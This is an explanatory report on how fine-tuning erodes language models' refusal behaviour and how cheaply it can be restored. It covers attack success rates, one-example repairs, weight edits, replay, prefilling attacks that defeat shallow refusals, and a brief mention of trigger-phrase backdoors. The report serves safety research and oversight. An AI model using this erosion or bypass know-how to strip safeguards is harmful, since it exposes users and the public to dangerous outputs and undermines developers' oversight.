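# Whether restoring an AI model's safety behaviour after drift is as cheap as eroding it

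## What erosion and restoration are, and how their costs are counted

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. Companies that offer such models to the public usually train them to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions or for code that breaks into other people's computers. If someone trains the model further, on harmful or even ordinary material, it may start to answer requests it used to refuse. *Erosion* means the loss of safety behaviour through later training, whether or not anyone intended it. *Restoration* means training or editing that brings the lost behaviour back. Many papers call it realignment or recovery.

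Eroding a model's safety behaviour and restoring it can both take very few examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, badly weakened the safeguards of two models with 13 examples, and Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restored refusals with one. These numbers alone don't show whether restoration is as cheap as erosion, because that also depends on what one counts as a cost and what one accepts as restoration.

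The question matters because some developers keep training a model after its release and can update it quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer, retrains that model on its users' reactions and can ship a new version every five hours. At one point the training rewarded Composer for asking questions instead of making risky edits, and staff noticed only because their monitoring showed a change in the editing rate. This was a coding habit, but a safety failure could arise the same way.

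Automatic tests check each Composer version before release, but slower reviews follow a separate schedule. The firm in *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) evaluates its AI agent once a fortnight. At its top speed, Cursor could release 67 versions in that time. *Reliability of AI Agents* estimates that after about five weeks without an evaluation (uncertainty range 1 to 21 weeks), the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest past update had happened.

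The *speed gap* is the difference between how fast a model's values can change and how fast people can notice and correct the change. "Values" here means only what the model will and won't do. Correction that took little training would narrow the gap, but only partly. An eroded model stays in use until people notice the fault, fix it and ship the fix, and reducing the training shortens only the fixing.

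### How a model comes to refuse

Developers start by training a model on a large body of text. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it gets and rarely refuses anything. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which tested several model families stage by stage, found that base models almost never refused but did so reliably after the next stage of training.

That next stage is usually *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Fine-tuning in general is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. In the supervised kind, each example pairs a request with the answer that the developer wants. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that answer more probable. In symbols, it minimises

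loss(θ) = − (average over examples) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, x for the request and yₜ for the t-th piece of the wanted answer. To teach refusal, developers mix in *safety examples*: harmful requests, each with a refusal or another safe answer. The share can be small. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work, puts it at about 5% of the data for safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

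*Preference training* uses two answers to each request, one the developer prefers and one the developer rejects. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The method works the same way whether the preferred answer is safe or harmful. Zhang, Li and colleagues broke models by labelling the harmful answer as the preferred one, then used the same methods to repair them.

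Olmo 3 is an open model family whose developers published the intermediate versions, so the effect of each training stage on safety can be measured. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, and supervised fine-tuning cut that to 3.0%. The preference stage then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning brought it only partly back down, to 3.9% in the finished model. So a little erosion can occur during a developer's own training.

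The way a developer trains a model to refuse may also affect how easy its refusals are to correct later. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised, reasoning-based and preference training on three models. No method made refusals both robust and easy to correct with small edits without reducing general ability.

### Counting refusals

Most studies of erosion and restoration report an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing:

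ASR = harmful requests answered ÷ harmful requests in the test

The name comes from security testing, and researchers use it even when the tester just types the request without attempting an attack. A common test set is HEx-PHI, which *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes as 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. Another language model usually judges whether each answer is unsafe.

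ASR is less precise than it looks, because it varies with the judge that scores the answers and with chance in the training. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic judges over the same 1,040 answers from two models and got rates between 1.9% and 7.7%. A human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned one small model several times on the same data with the same settings, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the random seed.

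This matters when a repaired model has an ASR of 3% and an undamaged one 1%, or when someone takes the damage figure from one paper and the repair figure from another. It doesn't threaten a finding that ASR fell from 75% to zero. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and are valid measurements of them. Rates from two papers that use different judges and different test requests can easily fail both conditions.

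A model can score an ASR of zero by refusing every request, so testers also count refusals of harmless requests. XSTest, one of the tests in *Olmo 3* (2025), includes 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. If restoration makes a model refuse more of these prompts, the model becomes less useful in a way that ASR alone does not measure.

### The cost ratio

The *cost ratio* is the amount of training needed to restore a behaviour divided by the amount that eroded it. A ratio below 1 means that restoring the behaviour takes less training than eroding it did. This definition doesn't specify how to measure training, and counting examples, the obvious method, can be misleading.

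In each training update, the program takes a batch of examples, calculates which change to the weights would lower the loss, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The learning rate controls the size of the move. Training usually goes through the whole data set several times. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) eroded refusals with 100 harmless examples and brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0% with 10 safety examples. Both runs made five passes over their data, but the erosion run used batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.00005, while the restoration run used batches of 8 and a learning rate of 0.00001. These settings give three quite different ratios of erosion to restoration, depending on what is counted.

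| Unit of cost | Erosion | Restoration | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct examples | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Updates to the weights | 25 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Updates × learning rate | 0.00125 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |

None of these ratios is the true one. The last row uses a rough proxy for how far the weights could have moved. The ratio varies fivefold depending on the unit, though in this case it stays below 1 in every row.

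The size of the damage run is an equally unreliable measure. In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Meta, answered 75.4% of the harmful requests after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples and 71.2% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues repaired the 5,000-example damage with 50 safety examples. The resulting ratio of 0.01 looks ten times better, but the last 4,900 examples had not made the model answer more harmful requests. More data can even do less harm. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness peaked at around 50 to 100 specially selected examples and then declined as the number grew. A fair ratio would compare the smallest run that does the damage with the smallest run that undoes it.

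Erosion and repair also depend on which weights the training can change. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. LoRA, a method that needs less compute, keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices B and A, so the model uses W + γBA, where γ is a constant. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA learns small and medium-sized data sets as well as full fine-tuning does, with a best learning rate about ten times higher. But two methods can teach a model a new task equally well and still erode its safety behaviour by different amounts. When Guo and colleagues trained on the 100 harmless examples with LoRA, ASR was 2.4%, compared with 75.4% for full fine-tuning, and it reached 44.8% only after 5,000 examples. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave the weights with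 very different structures. A ratio that compares a LoRA repair with damage from full fine-tuning therefore mixes two kinds of change.

Restoring a model's safety behaviour can leave its other abilities damaged. One version of Llama that Guo and colleagues had given extra safety training scored 66.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples cut that to 30.6%. The 50 safety examples restored the refusals but left the MMLU score at 32.7%, so the model was still broken for most practical purposes even though its ASR had recovered. Repair can also do harm itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues found DPO the most effective restoration method overall, but it noticeably lowered the general ability of one of the two models they repaired.

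Finding the fault also takes effort, and may often take more than the repair itself. Before starting even a ten-example repair, a developer has to know that the model needs one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. Erosion doesn't require this search. When harmless fine-tuning causes it, it takes no extra work, because the developer wanted that training anyway.

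### Three comparisons

"Restoration is cheap" can mean three different things, and a result about one does not apply to the others.

One can compare restoration with erosion, as the cost ratio does. This is the comparison that bears most directly on the speed gap.

Restoration takes far less data than the original safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists the data that Olmo 3's developers used, which included about 110,000 safety examples among 2.1 million in supervised fine-tuning and about 26,700 safety pairs among 150,000 in preference training. Ten examples are a tiny fraction of that, even allowing for the change of model. The difference matters in practice because, as *TRACE* (2026) points out, re-running the full safety training for every customised model would cost too much. But it doesn't show whether restoration takes as little data as erosion, which also needs very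 little compared with the original training.

Fast restoration is only partly reassuring, because the traces of earlier training that may explain it can also speed up relapse. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models to be safe, reversed the training, and then trained them to be safe again. The longer the original safety training had lasted, the faster the later round worked, which suggests that some trace of it survived the reversal. Bad behaviour followed the same pattern: models that had learned it and then lost it through benign training picked it up again within a few steps.

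The remaining comparison is between a repaired model and one that was never damaged. It measures the result of a repair rather than the effort the repair takes. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model in each pair on harmful examples, then gave both models identical safety training. Both refused almost everything in a standard test. When the researchers then gave both the same new dose of harmful training, the model that had already been trained on harmful examples deteriorated faster at first. This experiment closely resembles repair but isn't quite the same, because the first harmful training came before any safety training.

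### When a restoration counts as full

Cheap repair offsets fast damage only if the repair is complete, and completeness has at least three parts that a study can test separately.

A restored model should again refuse harmful requests on ordinary tests. Its attack success rate (ASR) should fall to about its level before the drift, without a jump in refusals of harmless requests. Nearly every restoration study measures at least ASR, which is the easiest requirement to meet.

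The refusals should also hold in unfamiliar contexts, such as requests unlike those in the repair data, other languages, long conversations, and especially prompts that resemble the material that did the damage. A model that answers no harmful requests in one test set may still answer some in another. Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model on roughly 10,000 refusals, and even before any damage it scored 0% on HEx-PHI but answered about 9.5% of the harmful requests in another set, StrongREJECT.

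And the repaired model should resist new damage as well as it did before. Yang and colleagues give this a usable form. Let R(M) be the ASR of a model M, and let G(M, q) be the rise in R after someone trains M on q harmful examples. Then

H(q) = G(repaired model, q) − G(undamaged model, q)

and a positive H(q) means that the repaired model breaks more easily. For a clean comparison the undamaged model should get the repair examples too. Otherwise the repaired one has simply had more safety training, and the extra training could hide a weakness.

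A repaired model can pass ordinary tests and still fail in unfamiliar contexts or under new damage. Physicists use the word *hysteresis* for systems whose state depends on their history as well as on present conditions. A piece of iron, for example, stays magnetic after the magnet is removed. A repaired language model shows hysteresis when it scores like an undamaged one on ordinary tests but behaves differently in either of those harder situations. In that case, a cost ratio of 0.1, measured when ordinary test results return to normal, understates the work required. The developer still has to repair the model more deeply, or repair it again sooner than last time.

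## Experiments that restore refusals with a few examples

By 2024 researchers already knew that eroding a model's safety behaviour takes very little training or money. Zhang and colleagues, in *Safety at One Shot*, cite earlier work in which 10 harmful examples, each used five times, broke the safeguards of an OpenAI model for less than $0.20. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* measured the damage in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the model's attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

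The same paper attributes this fragility to safety training mainly changing the first few words of an answer. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of those requests. When the testers started each of its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Ordinary text rarely continues such an opening with instructions for a crime, so a base model rarely does either. A model can therefore do well on safety tests even if training only makes a few opening words more probable. The usual training data doesn't teach it more than this, because people don't write examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns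 into a refusal.

Refusals of this kind fail once an answer has started badly. As testers supplied more of the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations from safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also mainly changes how answers begin. A safety-trained model gives the first words of a harmful answer a very low probability, so those words produce the largest updates. If erosion mostly changes a few opening words, a repair may only need to restore those words.

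### Ten safety examples after a hundred harmless ones

Guo and colleagues measured damage and repair on the same models. They used three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model of similar size from Alibaba: the model as released, one with 256 extra safety examples and one with about 10,000. They then fine-tuned every version on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives the ASR on HEx-PHI in per cent, averaged over two runs.

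| Version | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 extra | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 extra | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 extra | 0.0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
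| Qwen, 10,000 extra | 0.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

Extra safety training did not reliably protect models against full fine-tuning. The Llama version trained on 256 extra examples ended up worse than the one without them. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a second collection of harmless instructions, did similar damage (64.5% to 79.6%), as did fine-tuning on Alpaca for a Llama model that had learned to refuse through preference training (67.0%).

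Guo and colleagues also used two ranking methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose updates conflicted least with safety. The ASR of the Llama versions still reached 53% to 71%, so the damage did not depend on an unlucky choice of examples. A developer who fully fine-tunes a model on ordinary data at these settings will probably lose most of its refusals.

Repair with ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families. Guo and colleagues report that 50 safety examples are enough to repair the damage from 5,000 examples, but they don't give an attack success rate for that repair.

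For the smaller damage, the repair used 10 examples and the damage used 100, which is the ratio of 0.1 worked out earlier. Both runs made five passes over their data, so the ratio of passes is 1. Counting each use of an example on every pass gives 50 for the repair and 500 for the damage, so the ratio is still 0.1.

For the larger damage, it is fairer to compare the 50 repair examples with the first 100 harmless ones, which did nearly all the harm to refusals. That gives a ratio of 0.5. Guo and colleagues also didn't look for the smallest training runs that would cause the damage and repair it. If 10 harmful examples are enough to break a model, as in the earlier work on OpenAI's model, and 10 safety examples are needed to repair it, the ratio of repair examples to harmful ones is 1.

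LoRA made much more difference than the extra safety training. After 100 examples, no Qwen version trained with LoRA answered more than 4.5% of the harmful requests. The protection weakened with more data, and one Llama version answered 58.8% of them after 5,000 examples, but LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning in every comparison.

The difference is larger still for general knowledge. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples cut the released Llama model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing on its four-choice questions. The released Qwen model fell from 74.3% to 50.6%. With LoRA, the Llama model scored 65.3% and the Qwen model 71.7%.

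Restoring the refusals brought back little of this knowledge, as in the Llama version described earlier. In the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples, the MMLU score was 63.1% before the damage, 27.6% after it and 28.1% after the repair. The matching Qwen version went from 73.7% to 48.5% and then 50.7%. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the repair lowered the scores of both versions, from 66.5% to 55.8% for Llama and from 78.6% to 65.5% for Qwen.

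Guo and colleagues say the recovery largely preserves general ability. Except on BoolQ, this is true only when the repaired model is compared with the damaged one rather than the original. A developer whose training damaged a model this badly would probably discard it, so the 5,000-example case is a poor guide to careful commercial fine-tuning.

### A single refusal

Zhang and colleagues reduced the repair to one example. In it, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant apologises, declines and tells the user to follow security guidelines. They trained damaged models on this example for 10 passes. For GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, they used 10 examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts no fewer. The table shows the ASR in per cent for models they had first fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples.

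| Model | Before | After damage | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (10 examples) | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.0 |

Raising the number of harmful examples to 1,000 hardly changed the outcome. The repaired Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen models then scored 0.0%, 17.0% and 10.6%. The repair worked even when the harmful data included the same question about security checks paired with a harmful answer.

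Mistral and Qwen were safer after the repair than they had been originally. The single refusal therefore added some safety training as well as undoing damage, so comparing the repaired models with the undamaged ones does not measure recovery alone.

The repair was also fast. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries, which raised its attack success rate to 15.4%, then compared eight ways of dealing with the problem. Their own method reached a rate of 0% with 0.02 extra GPU hours, a little over a minute. The other seven needed between 0.04 and 2.45 hours, and only the slowest of them also reached 0%.

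Choosing the example took more machinery. Zhang and colleagues wrote refusals to 256 harmful requests and searched for the one that worked best. The search minimises

KL(original ‖ repaired) on harmful requests + KL(damaged ‖ repaired) on task requests + λ‖w‖²

where w marks which candidates go into the repair and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two models' output probabilities are. The last term keeps the calculation stable. A good example makes the repaired model act like the original on harmful requests and like the fine-tuned one on the task that the user wanted. The search therefore needs a copy of the original model. A developer who has that copy could also just go back to it, with no training at all, but would lose the task training.

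Zhang and colleagues don't say whether their GPU times include the search. This may not matter much, since they used the same example throughout, and less carefully chosen refusals also restored most of the model's safety. On the damaged Llama-2 model, a refusal about privacy cut the ASR from 95.2% to 1.2%, while one about malware cut it to 16.4%. Three refusals of vaguely worded harmful requests cut it to between 0.0% and 0.3%.

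The number of examples is a poor measure of the amount of training, though. Ten passes over one example make ten updates, as many as in the ten-example repair by Guo and colleagues. In the 2024 experiment, six updates were enough to take Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%, at the same learning rate that Zhang and colleagues used for repair.

The repair used ten updates, about 1.7 times the six used for the damage. This comparison is rough because each damaging update averaged over many more examples, and fewer than ten repair updates might have been enough. Still, counting updates removes most of repair's apparent advantage. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many passes their own damaging runs made, so we can't settle the comparison from their paper alone.

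#### Refusals of harmless requests

Neither paper counted how often a repaired model refuses harmless requests. Guo and colleagues used tests such as MMLU and BoolQ, which usually compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so a model that had started to refuse ordinary questions could score as well as before.

Zhang and colleagues have somewhat better evidence, because several of their tests require a written answer. After the repair, the Llama-2 model's score for database queries was unchanged at 99.4%, and its score on a test of general conversation went from 7.15 to 7.16 out of 10. These results make widespread refusal of ordinary requests unlikely, but the tests leave out the harder case of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

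In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues added the safety update directly to the model's weights and varied its strength. Below 0.8 times the standard strength, too much harmful behaviour remained. Above 1.2 times, the model began to refuse many harmless requests.

#### A retest with worse results

*TRACE*, which proposes a rival repair method, reports far weaker results for repair with a single refusal. It damages Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the newer Qwen3.5-9B with harmful examples from three collections, applies this repair and tests the models on StrongREJECT. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

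| Harmful examples | Llama, damaged | Llama, repaired | Qwen, damaged | Qwen, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82 | 0 | 97 | 64 |
| 500 | 90 | 33 | 95 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 87 | 98 | 98 |

The repair did almost nothing after 1,000 examples, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found it equally effective after 100 and 1,000. The number of examples may not be the cause, because the collections also differ in content. The test set, judge and training settings differ too, and the developers of a rival method have an interest in the result. But the automatic judges that Wan and colleagues compared differed by about six percentage points, so the choice of judge alone is unlikely to explain an 87-point gap. The one-example repair evidently depends on conditions that Zhang and colleagues did not vary.

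### Why so little training can be enough

The two recovery studies offer related explanations. Zhang and colleagues looked at the update that a safety example produces. For each weight matrix, the *gradient* g is a matrix of the same shape that gives the direction of the change. One can split it into a sum of simpler changes, ordered from largest to smallest:

g = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term changes the matrix along a single pair of directions, and σ gives its size. The share of the gradient in the first k terms is

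(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) ÷ (the sum of all the σ²).

For Llama-3.1-8B the first 20 terms held 92%, although the matrices have thousands of directions. Mathematicians call such a matrix approximately *low-rank*.

Part of this is arithmetic, since the gradient from a single example has one term per token and a short refusal therefore cannot change the weights in very many directions. More informatively, Zhang and colleagues compared the directions from one general refusal with those from the full set of 256 and found overlaps between 0.75 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. So one refusal pushes the weights in almost the same direction as the full set, which would explain why adding more examples gained little. Adding only the 20 largest terms to the weights was also enough to restore the refusals.

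They also prove that the number of updates needed does not grow with the size of the model. The proof assumes that the loss has low-rank curvature and that training cannot get stuck at a poor solution, so it explains the fast repair only if real models meet those conditions. In experiments, the repair converged within 10 passes on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

Guo and colleagues studied the model's internal processing instead. They argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves the internal signs of a harmful request in place but disturbs what they call *output routing*, the last stretch of processing, which turns those signs into a refusal. Their evidence has three parts.

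They began by measuring how sensitive refusals are to small changes in each block of weights. For this they used the Fisher information, an average over N safety examples:

F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

Its largest eigenvalue gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Extra safety training had lowered this value about a hundredfold through most of the network. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in one block of the last layer, so refusals had become fragile at the output end. For a comparison skill, answering science questions, the value rose there by a factor of only 1.2.

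Next they followed a harmful request through the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. After each layer they converted the internal state into scores for possible next tokens and calculated a refusal margin:

margin = highest score of a refusal word − highest score of a compliance word

In the undamaged model, the margin became positive in the late layers, and the model refused. The refusal signal survived in the damaged model, where the score for refusal words still rose, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and higher.

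Finally they copied internal states from the undamaged model into the damaged one, a technique called activation patching. The effect of a patch is

(margin after the patch − damaged margin) ÷ (undamaged margin − damaged margin).

Patching the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. Doing the reverse, from damaged to undamaged, made the margin negative.

The 96.9% is weaker evidence than it looks. A model chooses its next token from the state after the last layer, so copying that state from a model that refuses was bound to produce a refusal. The patches at earlier layers are more informative. In those, a state from the undamaged model passed through the damaged late layers and produced less than a full refusal, so those layers must have changed.

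Guo and colleagues also restored refusals without changing any weights, by starting the damaged model's answer with "I'm sorry". This cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. They take this as a sign that the model had retained its knowledge of what is harmful. But the 2024 work got the same effect from base models with no safety training, so the result may only show that a model tends to continue an apology as a refusal.

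Erosion probably also happens before the last layers. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined a Llama-2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical text. At the 13th layer, harmful and harmless requests had become harder to tell apart, and the refusal signal was about a quarter weaker. Almost none of that loss came from that layer's own weights, so it must have started in earlier layers.

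In each of these explanations, refusal depends on a small part of what a model computes, and a small change can alter whether the model refuses. This explains equally well why repairing refusal and damaging it both take little training, so it gives no reason to expect repair to take less.

### Repairs that edit the weights or use curvature

Some methods restore refusals by calculating a change to the weights, with little or no further training of the damaged model. The simplest makes a deliberately unsafe copy of the original model and uses the difference between the two:

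repaired = fine-tuned + λ(original − unsafe)

The number λ sets the strength. *TRACE* reports that λ is hard to choose when a company has many customers. With one such method, raising λ increased the share of safe answers from a maliciously fine-tuned Llama model from 10.5% to 74.4%. But the same setting cut a harmlessly fine-tuned model's score on its own task, summarising conversations, from 50.4% to 6.3%.

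The *TRACE* method trains the added weights in advance. It fine-tunes a copy of the original model on a mixture of harmful and harmless data, and after each step trains a small LoRA patch to restore refusals without hurting ordinary tasks. The developer can then add the same patch to every customer's model in about half a second. The patch cut the ASR to 0% in all six tests with purely harmful data and to 6% or less in six with mixed data, while task scores stayed within 1.7 percentage points. Each repair then takes almost no further work, but the training beforehand drew on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless examples.

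Chhabra and colleagues avoid gradient training altogether. They run harmful and harmless requests through the original model, average the internal states for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result, r, is a direction associated with refusal. They then change a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

where Π keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful requests and α sets the strength. On a harmless request that part should be nearly inactive, so the edit should do little.

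One experiment used five Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models that other people had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Four of the five still refused at least 99% of harmful requests on an ordinary test, so there was little to restore. Restoring refusals in the fifth, a Gemma model for finance, cut its attack success rate from 21% to 0% on that test and from 71.8% to 7.0% on harmful requests about finance.

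Unlike the two few-example studies, this one measured refusals of harmless requests. The refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. A cruder method, which adds the refusal direction on every request, raised the rate by 94 points on average. But the instructions were not chosen to sound dangerous, so this is an easier test than XSTest.

An edit without training has a cost of zero under the definition of the cost ratio, but Chhabra and colleagues still had to find a refusal direction and tune the strength of the edit for each model.

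Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, try to protect the customer's task more directly. Their method makes harmful answers less probable on condition that the loss on the task rises by no more than 0.1. The basic step is

Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L(harmful)

where ∇L(harmful) is the direction that raises the loss on harmful answers and H describes how sharply the task loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes the step large where the task would hardly suffer and small where it would suffer a lot. Calculating H for a whole model would take far too much computing power, so they approximate it and apply the method only to LoRA weights.

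They had eroded the safety behaviour of three models with one pover Dolly, some 15,000 harmless examples, using LoRA. The models' rate of answering harmful requests on another test set, AdvBench, rose to between 21% and 26%, and the repair lowered it to between 0% and 3%. In this case the repair also restored some lost ability. Qwen2.5-7B's score on school maths problems had fallen from 76.4% to 60.2%, and it rose to 75.1% after the repair. The damage was much milder than in Guo and colleagues' experiment with full fine-tuning, which may be why it was easier to reverse.

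### What harder tests find

Nearly all of these results come from testing models with 7 to 9 billion weights on single English requests. Guo and colleagues list model size and language as limits of their study. GPT-4.1 is the main exception on size, but it was also tested only on short requests.

A harder test begins the model's answer with a few words that don't belong to a refusal, to check whether safety training reaches past the opening, where shallow refusals are weakest. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, ran this test on models fine-tuned on Dolly, as did the study of curvature-based repair. The table compares the results with those from the ordinary AdvBench test for Llama-3.1-8B, showing the percentage of harmful requests the model answered. Vaccine and SaLoRA protect a model before or during fine-tuning, while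 Safe LoRA corrects the weight changes afterwards.

| Treatment | Ordinary test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 1.4 | 47.4 |
| Vaccine | 21.3 | 71.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 11.0 | 73.4 |
| SaLoRA | 8.1 | 69.3 |
| Curvature-based repair | 3.0 | 63.0 |
| Repair aimed at later tokens | 1.0 | 44.5 |

The curvature-based repair comes within two percentage points of the undamaged model on the ordinary test, but is about 16 points worse on the harder test. A developer who relied on the ordinary test would miss most of the remaining damage.

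The last row shows the method Bach and colleagues designed for this problem. They argue that safety training sends a weaker signal to later tokens than to early ones, and is therefore incomplete. Their repair identifies tokens that the base model favours more than the safety-trained model does, and lowers the scores of those tokens in harmful answers. It brought the model back to about its original level on the harder test, but that level was poor, since the undamaged model answered nearly half of the requests.

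This deeper repair also took more training. In their main experiments, the method used 330 harmful examples 20 times each, or 6,600 uses in total, plus a set of maths problems to preserve general ability. Zhang and colleagues used one refusal ten times. Neither they nor Guo and colleagues ran the harder test on their repaired models, so their results don't show whether a few safety examples restore anything beyond the opening words of a refusal.

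## Experiments that mix safety examples into fine-tuning

A developer can also try to prevent refusals from eroding by adding safety examples to the training data for each new task. Researchers who study how models learn one task after another call this *replay*, because the training repeats material from an earlier stage. Unlike a repair, which a developer makes only when a model needs it, replay adds training to every update, including updates that would have done no harm.

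### Early results, 2023 to 2024

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They used early base models with no safety training, so the examples had to create refusals rather than preserve existing ones. Without the safety examples, a LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples, or 2% to 5% of the mixture, made the answers much less harmful and hardly changed scores on general tests. With 2,000, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo.

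Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that already refused harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of test requests that drew a highly harmful answer, with the number of added safety examples in brackets.

| Fine-tuning data | No safety examples | Fewest | Middle | Most |
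|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8 | 72.1 (10) | 26.4 (50) | 23.0 (100) |
| 10 examples of an assistant that always obeys | 87.3 | 43.3 (3) | 40.0 (5) | 13.0 (10) |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 31.8 | 21.8 (250) | 19.7 (500) | 22.1 (1,000) |

Adding safety examples lowered the rate of harmful responses every time but never returned it to the model's original level, which was 1.8% in the test with 100 harmful examples. Even a low rate can mislead, because a model fine-tuned on a mixture can behave badly only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase.

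Ten safety examples mixed in with 100 harmful ones did far less than the ten that Zhang and colleagues used afterwards to repair GPT-4.1. The comparison is rough because the models and the number of passes differ. A plausible reason for the gap is that the mixture has ten harmful examples pushing the weights the other way for each safe one, while a repair has none. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a similar result. When about 30 examples from the models' earlier training were mixed into harmful data, the attack success rate (ASR) of two kinds of model still rose above 75%.

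Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternated the two kinds of training instead of blending them. Their program takes 100 steps on safety examples, then 900 on the customer's data, and repeats. In each phase it minimises

loss + (ρ/2)‖w − w′‖²

where w stands for the current weights, w′ for the weights at the last switch and ρ for the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps either phase from undoing too much of the other.

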